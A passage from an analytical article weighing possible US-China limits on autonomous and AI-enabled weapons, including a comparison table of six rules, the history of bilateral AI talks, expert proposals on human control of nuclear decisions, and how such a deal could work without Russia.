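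The Pentagon has already published Directive 3000.09, which would be its half of an exchange. The United States also sponsored a 2023 political declaration that calls for legal reviews and rigorous testing of military AI. Dozens of countries have joined it, but China has not. Bessent said in November 2026 that the new dialogue with China would cover testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), though this refers mainly to tests of advanced AI models. A 1999 American law is an obstacle because it bars military exchanges with the PLA that would expose it to certain kinds of sensitive operations. The Pentagon's lawyers would therefore have to approve what its engineers say.

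Test procedures are a better subject for mutual limits than test results. An enemy that learned a drone fails to recognise trucks in fog would know when to move its trucks. Disclosing a rule that every drone must pass fifty tests under jamming would reveal much less, and foreign analysts could ask about those tests when a drone behaves oddly. Perry World House says the standards and testing practices for AI are already partly public because the technology comes from companies, so governments could refer to them in an agreement more easily than to classified programmes. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also expects cooperation to start with limited technical exchanges, but warns that distrust could hold it back.

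The recipient could see whether a document arrived and whether it was detailed, but not whether the other army followed it. Either side could stop sending documents at any time, but it would gain no weapon by stopping, so breakout is hardly a concern. The benefit is also small. A Chinese analyst who knows the American test rules can judge a new American drone a little better. An American analyst would gain more from seeing the Chinese rules, because outsiders know so little about Chinese reviews.

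### The six rules compared

The entries on breaches and breakout are estimates that follow from the reasoning above.

| Rule | Chinese texts | American texts | Who could see a breach | Time to break out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all five characteristics | Proposed it in 2022 | Similar draft articles, not binding; opposes a treaty | Investigators, after an attack | Probably years, for little gain |
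| Stop command, time and area limits | Stop command in 2022; against time and area limits in 2026 | Time and area limits in the directive; no stop command | Investigators, with a wreck or a sealed mission file | Hours |
| No autonomous attacks on people | Distinguishes the two types of weapon; no ban | Stricter review for weapons aimed at people; no ban | The side under attack | Hours or days |
| Human decision on nuclear use | Lima statement | Lima statement; 2022 policy; 2024 law | Nobody outside the command system | Years, probably unseen |
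| Encounter rules and notification | Voluntary rules for crews; wants patrols to stay away | Voluntary rules for crews | Either side, at once | Immediate, but visible |
| Exchange of procedures | Supports exchanges; each state sets its own measures | Published directive; 1999 law restricts exchanges | The recipient, for the documents only | Immediate, for no gain |

The encounter rules with advance notice are the most realistic starting point. Both governments have signed something like them before, and neither would have to trust the other's account of its software. Repeating the Lima sentence would be easier still, but would add little. Among the rules that would limit the weapons themselves, the ban on autonomous attacks on people is the most worth arguing for, because it would protect the most people while restricting both armies only modestly. It would need an agreement to investigate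 suspicious attacks, because nobody could check compliance beforehand.

### Who is talking to whom

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi had agreed to them at Woodside. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese team led by the foreign ministry. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round under Biden.

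In 2025 the two governments had military contacts but no AI dialogue. Officers met under the maritime agreement in Shanghai in April and in Hawaii in November, and that month the two defence chiefs agreed to set up channels for defusing incidents. Such contacts have broken down before. According to USIP, an American institute that studies conflict, China suspended high-level military talks in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the presidents did not agree to resume them until they met at Woodside.

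Talks on AI resumed in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned September meeting as the first on AI under Trump. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, and their teams discussed AI alongside trade. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". At the summit a few days later, the presidents set up the dialogue and the incident channel. They promised another session in November, but on 17 November EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it.

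Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel are not arms control, since they have no enforcement or verification and do not restrain either country's AI. Lonergan prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate. By that standard, they should be judged on whether officials talk regularly before they need to. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to make a habit of talking.

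Which officials run the talks could affect any limits on weapons. According to Fudan University, diplomacy and science shaped the first round, but trade negotiators now coordinate most AI issues because they have the most regular channel. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department, which negotiates on autonomous weapons in Geneva, also handles AI. Washington has no single equivalent. Trade officials can keep a dialogue going when relations sour, but they are unlikely to settle what "impossible to terminate" means. They may also trade weapons rules for concessions on chips, which would make an agreement easier to reach but less likely to last.

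Experts outside government have made more detailed proposals. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, and in September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson proposes that only people be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or important infrastructure, because the country under attack could not easily tell whether the attack was ordered or caused by a malfunction. Jiang calls for an explicit ban on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacks nuclear command systems, and for a military hotline for AI incidents.

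Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Chinese diplomats rejected that phrase in 2016 as too vague, so Jiang's request is a small sign of movement, at least among Chinese academics. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, although the dialogue's work helps to inform official discussions, according to AsiaOne. Robin Geiss, the UN researcher who suggested a moratorium on technical thresholds at Tsinghua in the summer, thinks a global convention on military AI is unrealistic for now and would rather the two countries talked to each other, Yang reports.

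### A deal without Russia

Russia has shown the least interest of the three in limits on autonomous weapons. Hiebert recalls that in a UN debate in May 2023, a Russian diplomat acknowledged that many delegations prioritized human control and added, "For the Russian Federation, the priorities are somewhat different." Russia also has the most recent experience of using such weapons, so any deal between China and the United States would have to work without Russia.

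Some of the rules would work without Russia. Encounter rules concern only the two forces that meet. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and it lasted through the Cold War although China never joined. Exchanging test procedures and repeating the Lima statement would not make China or the United States more vulnerable to Russia.

Limits on the weapons themselves are more difficult, mainly for the United States, which plans for a possible war with Russia in Europe. If it destroyed its drones that hunt soldiers to satisfy China, it could not use them against the Russian army. China and Russia are partners, but Chinese planners are unlikely to ignore their land border of about 4,200 kilometres with Russia forever. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had the same weakness, because it did not bind China.

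The two governments could reduce the problem by limiting use but not possession. Many parties to the 1925 Geneva Protocol promised not to use gas against other parties but remained free to use it against outsiders. China and the United States could likewise promise not to use certain weapons against each other. Because both would keep the weapons for other enemies, neither could be sure that the other would hold them back in a crisis. A ban on possession would avoid that danger, but it would also leave both without those weapons against Russia.

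Russia could still be brought in on nuclear weapons. On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration does not mention AI, and it gives no time frame, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. It also repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which Russia had endorsed in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Seven weeks after the 2022 statement, Russia invaded Ukraine, and its leaders went on to make repeated nuclear threats. The new dialogue would be a natural place to ask Putin to accept the Lima sentence, but Washington and Beijing would be no better able to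 check Russia's compliance than each other's.
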